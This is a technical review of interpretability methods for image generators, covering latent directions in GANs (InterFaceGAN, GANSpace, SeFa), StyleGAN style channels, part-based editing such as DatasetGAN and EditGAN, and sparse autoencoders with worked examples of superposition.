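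The same procedure worked for artifacts. The team labelled 4,000 defective pictures by hand, fitted a hyperplane, and repaired pictures by moving their latent codes towards the side with better quality. They give examples but no numbers to compare with the FID improvements that Bau and colleagues measured after ablating artifact units.

InterFaceGAN needs a classifier, or a lot of manual labelling, for every attribute, so it can't find an attribute that nobody thought to label. It also can't correct the labels. For example, if the classifier partly uses grey hair to predict age, the age direction will probably add grey hair.

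### Entangled attributes

An edit often changes more than one attribute. In *InterFaceGAN*, an extended version of the work, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) moved 2,000 faces along each direction and scored the results again. The glasses direction in the Progressive GAN raised the glasses score by 0.24, but it raised the "male" score more, by 0.37, and the age score by 0.19.

One measure of this entanglement is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which equals n₁ᵀn₂ for vectors of length 1. It is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. The table compares this cosine with the correlation between the attributes across the generated faces, using figures from Shen and colleagues.

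| | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The training photographs had almost the same correlations, because the older people and the men in them wore glasses more often.

This overlap is hard to avoid in z. The entries of z are independent and have equal variance, so the correlation between two scores n₁ᵀz and n₂ᵀz is n₁ᵀn₂. If both attributes are linear in z and the generator reproduces a correlation between them from its training data, the two directions cannot be orthogonal. The overlap is therefore a sign that the generator has learned its data accurately rather than that the search for directions has failed.

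The remedy that Shen and colleagues propose is to remove from the first direction whatever it shares with the second:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)·n₂

If the unit vectors for age and glasses are n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then n₁ᵀn₂ = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. With λ = 1 for both, one unit step along n₁ raises the age score by 1 and the glasses score by 0.6. The projection of n₁ onto n₂ is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and subtracting it from n₁ gives n₁′ = (0.64, −0.48). This vector is perpendicular to n₂, since 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, so moving along it leaves the glasses score unchanged.

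With this correction, the code has to move farther to produce the same change in age score. Adding n₁′ raises the score by only 0.64, and raising it by a full unit requires moving the code a distance of 1.25 instead of 1. This distance grows as the two directions overlap more, and if they coincide, n₁′ is zero and the edit is impossible.

To protect several attributes, the method subtracts the part of n₁ that lies in the subspace spanned by their directions. In the published examples, an uncorrected age edit tended to make faces look male, and projecting out the gender direction stopped this. Shen and colleagues also added glasses while holding age and gender steady, although in one picture the hair blended into the background.

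Projection guarantees only that the linear score n₂ᵀz stays the same. If this score predicts glasses poorly, glasses may still appear. Projection also does not protect anything that has no direction of its own, such as a person's identity. Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure how much ordinary edits in the Progressive GAN changed identity, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the maximum). Smile edits scored 0.24, glasses edits 0.55 and gender edits 0.61.

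### Editing w instead of z

Another way to address entanglement is to edit StyleGAN's intermediate vector w, whose distribution can adapt to the training data. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments on a StyleGAN trained on a more varied set of faces. Editing w preserved identity better than editing z for most attributes. The change in identity fell from 0.47 with z to 0.28 with w for age edits and from 0.49 to 0.37 for glasses, but rose slightly for pose, from 0.41 to 0.46. The benefit was greatest for large edits. Turning a head a long way by editing z could also change the skin colour, which happened less with w.

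Almost all the attribute directions in w were perpendicular to one another, but moving a face along the age direction still added glasses. Projection can't fix this, because the directions have almost no overlap to subtract. Shen and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN had learned age and glasses as a combined style, so its age direction included glasses even though it was perpendicular to the separate glasses direction. In the example they show, editing in z with projection worked better.

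The extended paper adds another possible explanation, that a flat boundary may describe the attributes poorly in w, where the codes have a more complicated distribution. A low cosine between two directions is also weaker evidence of separate attributes in w than in z. The covariance of two scores is n₁ᵀΣn₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the codes. In z, every direction has the same variance, so perpendicular directions have uncorrelated scores. In w the variances differ, so the covariance can be large even when n₁ᵀn₂ is zero.

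### Finding directions without labels

Three methods from 2020 removed the need for an attribute classifier. Each produces a set of directions, and people then look at pictures edited along each direction to decide what it means.

**Directions of greatest variation.** In *GANSpace*, Härkönen and colleagues used principal component analysis, or PCA. Given a cloud of points, PCA finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. This would be pointless in z, which spreads equally in every direction. For StyleGAN, they instead drew a million random z vectors, computed w for each, and found the principal components of these w vectors. If the columns of V are the components, the edit is

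w′ = w + Vx

where each entry of x acts as a slider for one component.

BigGAN, a large GAN that generates a chosen class of object, has no w. Here the team applied PCA to the activations y of the first linear layer, then translated each component back into z. If xⱼ is the position of sample j along a component, the corresponding direction u is the one that minimises

Σⱼ ‖u·xⱼ − zⱼ‖²

This finds the change in z that best corresponds to a change along the component. The whole procedure took about 1.5 hours for BigGAN on a desktop computer and two minutes for StyleGAN.

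The team tested BigGAN and eight StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 models, covering subjects such as faces, cars, cats, churches and landscapes. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the first 100 of the 512 components accounted for 85% of the variance in w. Across all the models, large changes in viewpoint or shape occurred only in about the first 20 components, and later ones changed appearance and detail.

A comparison with random directions supports the claim that the order of the components matters. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight components of a cat picture and randomised the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat and background changed. Randomising only the first eight had the opposite effect. Using eight random directions instead gave no such separation.

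Even so, the main evidence is visual. The paper doesn't report how often people agreed on what a component meant, and the team found its best edits by trying sliders by hand. PCA also doesn't guarantee that each component controls only one attribute. For faces, the second component mixed head rotation with gender, although applying it only to StyleGAN's first three layers gave a purer rotation. Haas and colleagues later used PCA, labelled directions and projection in the h-space of diffusion models.

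**Directions that the first layer amplifies.** Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needed no samples at all. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the first step in the generator, y = Az + b. Replacing z with z + a·n changes the output to

y′ = y + a·An

The change a·An is the same for every picture. If An is zero, moving along n does nothing, so SeFa looks for the n of length 1 that makes ‖An‖² as large as possible. Adding the constraint nᵀn = 1 with a Lagrange multiplier λ and setting the derivative to zero gives

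AᵀA n = λn

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, the directions that this matrix scales without turning. A unit eigenvector n with eigenvalue λ satisfies ‖An‖² = λ, so SeFa ranks the directions by eigenvalue. If A triples the first entry of z and leaves the second unchanged, then AᵀA has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and SeFa ranks the direction of the first entry highest. In StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into styles. To edit several layers jointly, a user stacks their matrices. The calculation takes less than a second.

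SeFa and GANSpace are closely related. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights and GANSpace as PCA on the latent vectors. For a first linear layer that receives z with equal variance in every direction, the two methods should find the same directions. The covariance of the layer's output y is then AAᵀ, and translating its principal components back to z gives the eigenvectors of AᵀA. In StyleGAN the methods can differ, because GANSpace looks for directions in which w varies most, while SeFa looks for directions to which the layers respond most strongly.

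Shen and Zhou tested how many directions people could interpret by showing ten annotators the 50 strongest directions for different groups of layers in five generators. The annotators counted the directions that caused an obvious change and those that had a clear meaning. In the earliest layers, both counts were 10 for cars and 9 for street scenes, so the annotators could not interpret about four in five of these directions. In the later layers of a church generator, the two counts were 48 and 50.

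They also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN by editing 2,000 faces from the same Progressive GAN. The table shows how three scores changed.

| Direction | "Male" score | Age score | Glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN, gender | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, age | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, glasses | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| SeFa, gender | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| SeFa, age | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
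| SeFa, glasses | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

SeFa controlled gender almost as strongly as the supervised method, but its gender edits also changed age much more. Its table rows for gender and glasses are identical, which suggests that it had no separate direction for glasses. Shen and Zhou acknowledge this failure and explain that glasses are too small a variation to score highly on ‖An‖². But SeFa also found directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness, for which they had no classifier.

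A direction found by SeFa may change the first layer's output a lot without changing the picture in a large or meaningful way. Later layers can suppress the change, as Bau and colleagues saw when they tried to insert doors into the sky. SeFa also forces its directions to be perpendicular. The age and gender directions from InterFaceGAN have a cosine similarity of 0.49 in the same kind of generator, so no perpendicular set can contain both.

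**Directions that a second network can tell apart.** Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, started from the observation that random directions usually change several things at once and so resemble one another. They trained a set of K directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, while the generator stayed fixed. Each training example consists of two pictures, one from z and one from z + ε·nₖ, where k and ε are random. The reconstructor sees both pictures and has to work out which direction separates them (k) and how far the code moved (ε). The loss is

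cross-entropy(k, k̂) + 0.25 · |ε − ε̂|

where k̂ and ε̂ are the reconstructor's guesses. Training adjusts the directions as well as the reconstructor, so it favours directions whose effects are easy to distinguish. The second term encourages gradual effects. Without it, a direction could satisfy the first term by turning every picture into the same fixed picture. The vectors also need a fixed length, because otherwise they grow until a shift produces nearly the same picture from any z.

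Voynov and Babenko tested four generators, for handwritten digits, anime faces, celebrity faces and ImageNet objects, with 64 to 200 directions each. They measured success in two ways. First, they compared the reconstructor's accuracy at identifying these directions with its accuracy on random directions and on the axes of z. Second, eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision looked at edits of ten random codes per direction. They marked a direction as interpretable only if it had a consistent effect and changed a single, easily understood factor.

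The most useful discovery was a direction in BigGAN that removes the background and leaves the object. Researchers used it to create training data for a network that locates the main object in a photograph. The method's main advantage over InterFaceGAN is that it found this direction without anyone deciding in advance to look for it.

The human check is necessary because distinguishable effects may not be simple. A direction that always adds both wrinkles and glasses is easy to tell from one that turns the head, so minimizing the loss does not require splitting it. Unlike SeFa, the method allows any angle between directions. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) chose it for that reason. Voynov and Babenko compared perpendicular with unrestricted directions of length 1 and found similar sets of edits, although the unrestricted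 version could find more.

### How far a direction can go

An edit can fail even when it starts in the right direction. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, studied simple edits such as zooming or shifting the picture. A computer can apply these edits to any generated picture, which creates a target image without human labels. They looked for a movement in latent space that makes the generator produce that target. With the generator's weights fixed, such edits had a limited range, which they attributed to biases in the training data.

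To test this explanation, they trained DCGANs on handwritten digits with and without augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training pictures. They measured success by the pixel error between the edited picture and its target. Augmentation increased the range of successful edits, and so did training the generator and the direction together. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the training data partly limits this range, but the pictures were very simple. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, none of the three approaches produced realistic edits, and joint training did worst.

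The principal components of larger models fit the same explanation. Härkönen and colleagues found no component that shifted a face sideways in StyleGAN2, which was trained on carefully aligned face photographs. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while family cars appeared in woods or on city streets, much as in advertisements. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) later calculated paths directly from a generator's weights and gave a way to account for dataset bias.

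The training data doesn't set a hard limit, however. InterFaceGAN could turn heads to profile even though its training set had few profile photographs. A generator can apparently extend a change that its training data partly covers, such as rotating a head, more easily than one the data excludes, such as moving a face when all the training faces are aligned to the same position.

The distribution of z also limits how far an edit can go. For a direction n of length 1, nᵀz follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from the hyperplane. An edit that goes further produces codes that almost never occurred in training. Shen and colleagues found that faces beyond this distance no longer looked like the same person. The usable range also varies between directions. In StyleGAN2, the first ten or so principal components worked up to about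 two standard deviations either way, while one for the roundness of a face worked up to 20.

### Is an attribute a straight line?

Every method here moves the code in a straight line. If score = λ · nᵀz holds, the same step should have the same effect on every face. The edits by Shen and colleagues show that this is often a good approximation near the boundary, but several results from *GANSpace* contradict it. A direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child. Make-up directions worked on women's faces but did little on men's. Combining the directions for "masculine" and "adult" produced every combination except a masculine child. In these cases the effect depends on where the edit starts, so no constant λ can describe it.

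The meaning of a direction can also depend on the picture. Härkönen and colleagues found a component in BigGAN that zoomed in for every class of object they tried, but a direction that made pictures bluer could suggest winter for one class and night for another. They also found that several components could produce similar effects, so an attribute may have no single direction of its own. Hairstyle doesn't vary between two extremes, and Shen and Zhou found several directions for different styles.

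A latent direction is therefore best treated as a local approximation that works for many starting points and moderate steps. For larger changes, Shen and colleagues suggested non-linear edits. A linear edit can also be applied to only some of the network's layers. In their StyleGAN experiments, changing w at all 18 layers raised the pose score by 0.51, and changing it at only the first two raised it by 0.42. The effect on gender was even more concentrated, with the third and fourth layers producing 0.44 of the full 0.45. The effect on age was spread out, and no group of layers produced more than 0.23 of the full 0.54. StyleSpace, a later approach, edits individual style channels rather than whole layers.

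## Style channels and feature maps in StyleGAN

StyleGAN computes style values from the latent code w, and each value scales the feature map of a single unit. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2021) treated every style value as a separate coordinate and called the resulting space StyleSpace, or s. Changing one coordinate of s therefore both edits a latent code and intervenes on a unit.

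### One number per channel

Wu and colleagues worked with StyleGAN2, whose styles keep the scale from the original StyleGAN but drop the shift. Suppose A_c is the feature map of channel c as it enters a convolution, s_c is its style value, and K_jc is the filter that connects it to output map j. The convolution then computes

output_j = (1/d_j) · Σ_c K_jc ∗ (s_c · A_c)

where ∗ stands for convolution and d_j is a number that keeps the output at a standard size. Setting s_c to zero removes channel c from the sum at every position, much like ablating the unit. Raising s_c amplifies the channel wherever it is already active.

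Schaerf (2024) points out in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* that no entry of the latent code belongs to a particular part of the picture. A style value has no position either, but it can still have a local effect because it scales a feature map. If that map is active only around the eyes, scaling it changes mostly the eyes.

A generator for 1024 × 1024 pictures has 9,088 style values. Of these, 6,048 scale feature maps, and the other 3,040 belong to small layers that convert the feature maps at each resolution into colours. When Wu and colleagues added strong random noise to the values in the colour layers, only the colours in the picture changed, so they looked for controls among the values that scale feature maps.

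Because w has only 512 entries, ordinary samples fill only a 512-dimensional slice of style space, and changing a single style value usually leaves that slice. This allows edits that no change to w could produce, but it also allows combinations of styles that training seldom or never covered. Wu and colleagues saw both effects when they searched for codes that reproduce real photographs. Searching in s gave the closest reproductions but the least natural edits, while searching in w did the reverse.

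### Comparing z, w and s

To compare the three spaces, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used classifiers to score each one on 31 attributes, such as smiling. A predictor then learned to recover these scores from the latent codes. This gives a table of weights R_ij, which measure how much coordinate i contributes to predicting attribute j. Three scores summarise the result:

- Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for only one attribute. For coordinate i, it is 1 − H(P_i), where P_i is the coordinate's weights divided by their sum, and H is the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The overall score averages over coordinates and gives more weight to the important ones.
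- Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate. The calculation is the same, but it runs over the coordinates for each attribute.
- Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

With two attributes, for example, a coordinate that splits its weight evenly scores 0 for disentanglement, one that splits it 90 to 10 scores 0.53, and one that affects a single attribute scores 1. *StyleSpace Analysis* gives these results for faces:

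| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| s | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The predictor does almost equally well with w and s, as expected, since w determines s. s improves on w in how it arranges the information. These scores show that researchers can often use the axes of s as they are. Because the scores measure individual coordinates, rotating the axes would change them, so a low score for z does not mean that z lacks good latent directions.

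### Finding channels that control one attribute

Wu and colleagues first looked for channels that affect one region of the image. They calculated the gradient of the image with respect to each style value, which shows where a small change in that value would alter the image. They compared the area each channel affected with the regions that a segmentation network had labelled, such as hair or mouth, and kept the channels that matched the same region across many images.

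In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels passed this test. Clothes accounted for 35% of them and hair for 21%, but eyes for only 1.4%. Local channels do not always have a clear meaning. Wu and colleagues examined the 20 most local channels in each of nine regions and judged 103 of the 180 meaningful, including 19 for eyebrows but only six for eyes. They made these judgements themselves and counted channels with similar effects separately.

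A second method starts from an attribute and needs only 10 to 30 example pictures that have it. Each example's style values are first expressed as differences from the average over all generated pictures, in standard deviations. The method then ranks the channels by

|mean difference over the examples| / standard deviation over the examples

A channel ranks highly if its value is unusual in the examples and similar across them. For instance, if faces with glasses consistently have a high value in one channel while their other channels vary as usual, that channel is a good candidate for controlling glasses.

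Wu and colleagues started with 40 common face attributes and excluded 14 that were rare in the generated pictures, subjective or hard to define as a change. They found single-channel controls for 16 of the remaining 26. One channel controlled smiling, while eight channels could each alter a fringe. Black and blond hair shared a channel, and the earring control also affected gender. They found no single channel for "young", although wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had one. The method also missed two eyebrow attributes for which the gradient method had found channels.

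Wu and colleagues compared their edits with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN by changing a target attribute by a fixed amount and measuring how much the classifier scores for other attributes changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the single-channel edits changed other attributes and the person's identity less. But all three attributes were among the 16 with a single-channel control, so the comparison doesn't cover the ten without one. The classifiers also made mistakes. The lipstick classifier could label a man who was plainly wearing lipstick as not wearing any, so they measured changes in its score rather than its yes-or-no answers.

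### Finding parts by clustering activations

The gradient method relies on a segmentation network to identify the parts of a picture. In *Editing in Style* (2020), Collins, Bala and colleagues had already found parts without one. In a layer with C channels, each grid position has C activations, which form a vector describing a patch of the picture. Collins and colleagues collected these vectors from 200 generated pictures and grouped them with spherical k-means, which clusters vectors that point in similar directions. The algorithm is not given the vectors' grid positions.

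In StyleGAN's first 32 × 32 layer, the clusters matched eyes, noses and mouths in faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. A person could name a cluster after looking at five to ten pictures. Collins and colleagues chose the layer and the number of clusters by eye, so the match is clear partly because of those choices.

They then measured how strongly each channel is associated with each part:

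M_kc = (1/NHW) · Σ A²_nchw · U_nkhw

Here A_nchw is the activation of channel c at row h and column w of picture n, and U_nkhw is 1 if that position belongs to cluster k and 0 otherwise. N is the number of pictures, and H and W are the height and width of the grid. Each channel has zero mean and unit variance, so its M values add up to 1 over all clusters. If M is 0.6 for eyes, 60% of the channel's squared activation falls on the eyes. M tends to be higher for larger parts, since a channel whose squared activation is spread evenly over the picture would have an M of about 0.2 for a part that covers 20% of it.

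To copy the eyes from a reference face to a target face, the method changes each style value of the target:

s_new = s_target + q_c · (s_reference − s_target)

Setting q_c to 1 copies the reference's style for channel c, and setting it to 0 keeps the target's. The method goes through the channels in descending order of M for eyes, ignoring those with an M below 0.1, and sets q_c to 1 for each until the expected effect on the rest of the picture, Σ q_c(1 − M_kc), reaches a limit.

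Across 50,000 edited faces, edits to the eyes and mouth mostly changed those parts, but edits to the nose also slightly altered the rest of the face. Changing a bed sometimes altered the picture on the wall. FID rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms, so the edited pictures were somewhat further from real ones. An earlier method that pastes activations from one picture into another also scored 5.4 on faces, even though it left visibly misaligned noses, so FID is a poor guide to the realism of local edits. *StyleFusion* (2021) later combined these clusters with style space to control separate parts of a picture.

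### Learning parts from a few labelled pictures

Clustering finds fairly coarse parts. In *DatasetGAN*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021) used a small number of labelled pictures to identify much finer ones, such as 34 parts of a face. They enlarged all of StyleGAN's feature maps to the size of the picture and stacked them, which gave each pixel a vector of 5,056 activations. Keeping the generator fixed, they then trained ten three-layer classifiers to predict each pixel's label from its vector, and took a majority vote.

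One person labelled all the training pictures: 16 faces, 16 cars, 30 birds, 30 cats and 40 bedrooms. Labelling a face took about 19 minutes. Zhang and colleagues then generated 10,000 pictures with automatic labels, removed the 10% on which the classifiers were least certain, and trained an ordinary segmentation network on the rest. They tested this network on real photographs.

With 16 labelled cars, the network reached an average IoU of 45.6% over 12 car parts, compared with 28.7% for a semi-supervised method that used the same labels. With 25 labelled cars, it performed about as well as a network trained on 2,600 labelled photographs. DatasetGAN did not match full supervision on every task, although the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* calls it comparable to fully supervised methods. It placed 46.4% of landmark points on birds within a set distance of the correct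 position, compared with 65.0% for full supervision.

These results imply that a part such as a headlight produces similar activations in many different cars, since otherwise 16 examples would not be enough. But the number 16 is a little misleading, because a single 1024 × 1024 face supplies about a million labelled pixels. The classifier is a probe on all the layers at once, so it does not show which layer holds the information about a part.

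*EditGAN* (Ling, Kreis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of classifier to edit pictures. It first finds a latent code that reproduces a photograph, working in a space called w+, which has a separate copy of w for each layer. The classifier labels the parts of the picture, and the user repaints the labels, for example by enlarging a wheel. EditGAN then uses gradient descent to search for a change to the code that makes the predicted labels match the repainted ones inside the edited area while keeping the picture the same outside it.

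The resulting change is a latent direction that can often be added to the codes of other pictures. Finding one took 11.4 seconds with 30 optimisation steps, and applying it took 0.4 seconds. If it causes unwanted changes in a new picture, a few more optimisation steps can reduce them.

Ling and colleagues tested the method by making neutral faces smile. They found the smile direction from a single face, using a classifier trained on 16 labelled faces. The table shows how often a separate classifier then detected a smile and how well the edit preserved the person's identity (higher is better). MaskGAN is a generator that takes labelled parts as input, and StyleGAN2 Distillation trains a new network for each edit.

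| Method | Labels | Smile detected | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGAN | 30,000 part masks | 77.3% | 0.461 |
| Editing in Style, with an improved encoder | none | 41.8% | 0.660 |
| InterFaceGAN | 30,000 attribute labels | 83.5% | 0.730 |
| EditGAN | 16 part masks | 91.5% | 0.705 |
| EditGAN, 30 extra steps | 16 part masks | 85.8% | 0.745 |
| StyleGAN2 Distillation | 30,000 attribute labels | 98.3% | 0.782 |

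EditGAN beats InterFaceGAN on both measures only with the extra steps. Without them, it was about equal to InterFaceGAN when Ling and colleagues varied the strength of the edits. EditGAN's clearest advantages are that it needs far fewer labels and can make edits, such as resizing a headlight, for which nobody has a large set of labelled photographs.

### StyleGAN's design and its narrow datasets

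Some of these findings do not depend on styles, since Collins and colleagues found similar clusters in face and bedroom Progressive GANs, which have no style values. StyleGAN added a built-in way to adjust each channel across the whole picture.

The face photographs used to train StyleGAN are aligned, so eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same places every time. This makes it hard to tell whether a channel controls mouths or whatever lies in the lower middle of the picture. Alignment cannot explain everything, because pictures of bedrooms, cats and cars are less uniform, and Collins and colleagues could still transfer parts between pictures with different viewpoints.

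Aligning the training photographs may still have helped. Wu and colleagues found that 30.9% of channels had a local effect in the face generator, 15.3% in the car generator and only 7.8% in the bedroom generator. One would expect this pattern if less uniform pictures were harder to separate into local controls. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment, because the local channels covered nine kinds of region in faces and only five in bedrooms. A bedroom channel for some other object might have had no region to match. Training the same generator on aligned and unaligned versions of the same photographs would be a better test.

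None of these experiments used a generator that produces many kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues needed a separate StyleGAN for each category and left a large, diverse set of classes to future work. Ling and colleagues also used separate generators for cars, faces, cats and birds. Their face edits transferred to portraits from an art collection, which look quite different from the training photographs but still show faces. They expected street scenes to be difficult because the method can edit only pictures that the GAN can generate. *Optimizing Latent Space Directions For GAN-based Local Image Editing* (2021) described local attributes as still difficult to control, despite much progress on global edits.

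Within these narrow categories, many of StyleGAN's style channels were already close to disentangled, so researchers could search them for useful controls without first training a dictionary of features. Each style value scales one feature map before the convolution mixes the channels, so each axis of s, unlike the axes of z, corresponds to a specific feature map. The channels don't match attributes exactly, since some attributes share a channel and others have none of their own.

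## Sparse features and how they differ from units and directions

Labelling works best for units that respond to only one kind of thing. Dissection left many GAN units without a clear concept, and polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts, may be one reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add a causal condition to this usual definition: changing the unit must also change the model's behaviour for each of those concepts.

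A label such as "sofa" describes only part of what a polysemantic unit does, and ablating the unit also affects the rest. Several units can also share one concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) identify both problems as weaknesses of methods that match concepts to single units. Tousi and colleagues had already encountered both problems with artifact units.

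A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions in a layer's activations, and it can learn many more of them than the layer has units.

### Superposition

The main reason to expect more directions than units is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units but has to represent trees, doors and windows. It could use the direction (1, 0) for trees, (0, 1) for doors and (0.6, 0.8) for windows. At a position where the window feature has strength 2 and the others are absent, the activation is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so both units are active although only a window is present. The first unit responds to trees and windows, and the second to doors and windows, so both are polysemantic.

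This arrangement causes interference. Projecting the activation onto (1, 0) to measure "tree" gives 1.2, even though there is no tree. A tree of strength 1.2 together with a door of strength 1.6 would produce exactly the same activation as the window. The window is the better guess only if few things usually appear at one position. Interference is milder in a real layer, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions.

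Superposition, the idea that motivated SAEs, is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units do not prove it, citing work in which such units arose even though the network had enough units for all its features. They add that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features even without superposition. An SAE that works well is therefore only weak evidence for superposition.

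Whether single units are meaningful also depends on the type of layer. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each unit separately, so the layer treats its axes differently from other directions. In a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, no operation singles out the axes, and a feature may lie in any direction. This may help to explain why Bau and colleagues found so many meaningful units in GANs, whose convolutional layers use such activation functions. There is less reason to expect single entries to be meaningful in the transformer blocks that many diffusion models use.

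### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger network, whose weights stay fixed. Let x be an activation vector with d entries. Stevens and colleagues use a standard version:

h = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

f = ReLU(h)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first two lines are the encoder. It turns x into a longer vector f, which has one entry for each sparse feature and is mostly zeros. The third line is the decoder, which produces x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions, plus the constant b_dec. Training minimises

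‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the strengths of all the active features, and λ controls how much this sum contributes to the loss. The loss uses the sum because the number of active features, though a more direct measure of sparsity, stays the same under almost any small change to the weights, so its gradient is almost always zero and can't guide training.

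Many SAEs fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, an SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving the strength of every feature.

The penalty also makes features too weak, an effect called shrinkage. In the window example, a strength of s gives a loss of (2 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE would assign a strength of 1.8 instead of 2.

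A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty. Instead, it keeps the k largest entries of h and sets the rest to zero. For example, the dictionary could be the three directions above, with k = 1, no constants, and an encoder that projects the activation onto each direction. The activation (1.2, 1.6) then gives 1.2 for trees, 1.6 for doors and 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2 for windows. The SAE keeps only the window feature, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This reconstructs the activation exactly from one feature, although both units are active. Without the window direction, the best one-feature reconstruction would be (0, 1.6), with a squared error of 1.44.

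With k = 2, the same encoder would also keep the door, and the decoder would return (1.2, 3.2). Training can adjust the encoder to reduce such errors, but the encoder must still estimate the right combination in one pass. Older dictionary-learning methods search for the best combination separately for each activation, which is too slow for large networks. In language models, Barez and colleagues report typical values of k from 32 to 150. A variant called Batch TopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.

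### Dictionary size and dead features

Researchers choose the number of features before training, usually as a multiple of d. A larger dictionary can describe finer distinctions, and a feature from a small SAE may split into several in a larger one instead of staying unchanged alongside new features. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

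A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because another feature already covers that word and includes part of the same direction. In an image model, a "tree" feature might similarly miss palm trees, so a picture could contain a tree even when the feature is inactive.

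Some features never, or almost never, activate. These dead features can make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. A feature may initially point to a region where few activations lie, or a strong penalty may stop it from activating before it becomes useful. One remedy is to restart dead features periodically on examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. Another is to begin training with a small penalty and increase it slowly.

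### Editing with a sparse feature

An SAE never reconstructs x perfectly, so replacing x with x̂ would change the output even without an edit. Stevens and colleagues avoid this by first computing the error, x − x̂. They then change one feature, decode the result and add the error back. If the edit changes the strength of feature i from fᵢ to α, everything else cancels:

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ) · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. The edit has the same form as moving a latent code along a direction. The difference is that the size of the step depends on how active the feature already is. Setting α to zero removes the feature where it is present and does nothing where it is absent.

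In the toy layer, ablating the window feature turns (1.2, 1.6) into (0, 0). Ablating the first unit instead gives (0, 1.6), the activation for a door, and would also delete every tree in the picture. This example illustrates the argument for sparse features, but it assumes that the SAE has found the directions the network actually uses.

### Units, components, labelled directions and sparse features

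On a convolutional layer or a transformer that processes image patches, the SAE usually encodes each position separately, so each sparse feature has its own grid of activations over the picture, much like a unit's feature map. The clustering that Collins and colleagues used on StyleGAN is similar to an SAE with k = 1, since it assigned each position to one cluster, as the SAE assigns each position to one feature. With a larger k, an SAE can assign several features to the same position, such as "window" and "dark".

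| | Labels needed to find it | Number available | Local in the image? | How it gets a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | None | One per channel | Yes, through its feature map | Overlap with labelled objects, or people look at pictures that activate it |
| Principal component | None | At most one per dimension | Not in a latent code | People look at edited pictures |
| Supervised direction | Yes, for every attribute | One per labelled attribute | Not in a latent code | The label supplies the name |
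| Sparse feature | None | Set before training, usually several times the number of dimensions | Yes, if the SAE encodes each position | People or a language model look at examples that activate it, or researchers match it to labelled data |

Researchers still have to name sparse features, as they do the GAN directions that *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) describes as unsupervised. There is more to name with an SAE, because its dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features.

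Unlike principal components, sparse features don't have to be perpendicular to one another. The window and tree directions in the toy layer have a cosine of 0.6, so no set of principal components could include both. PCA also ranks directions by how much variation they explain, which puts rare features at a disadvantage, much as SeFa's ranking did with glasses.

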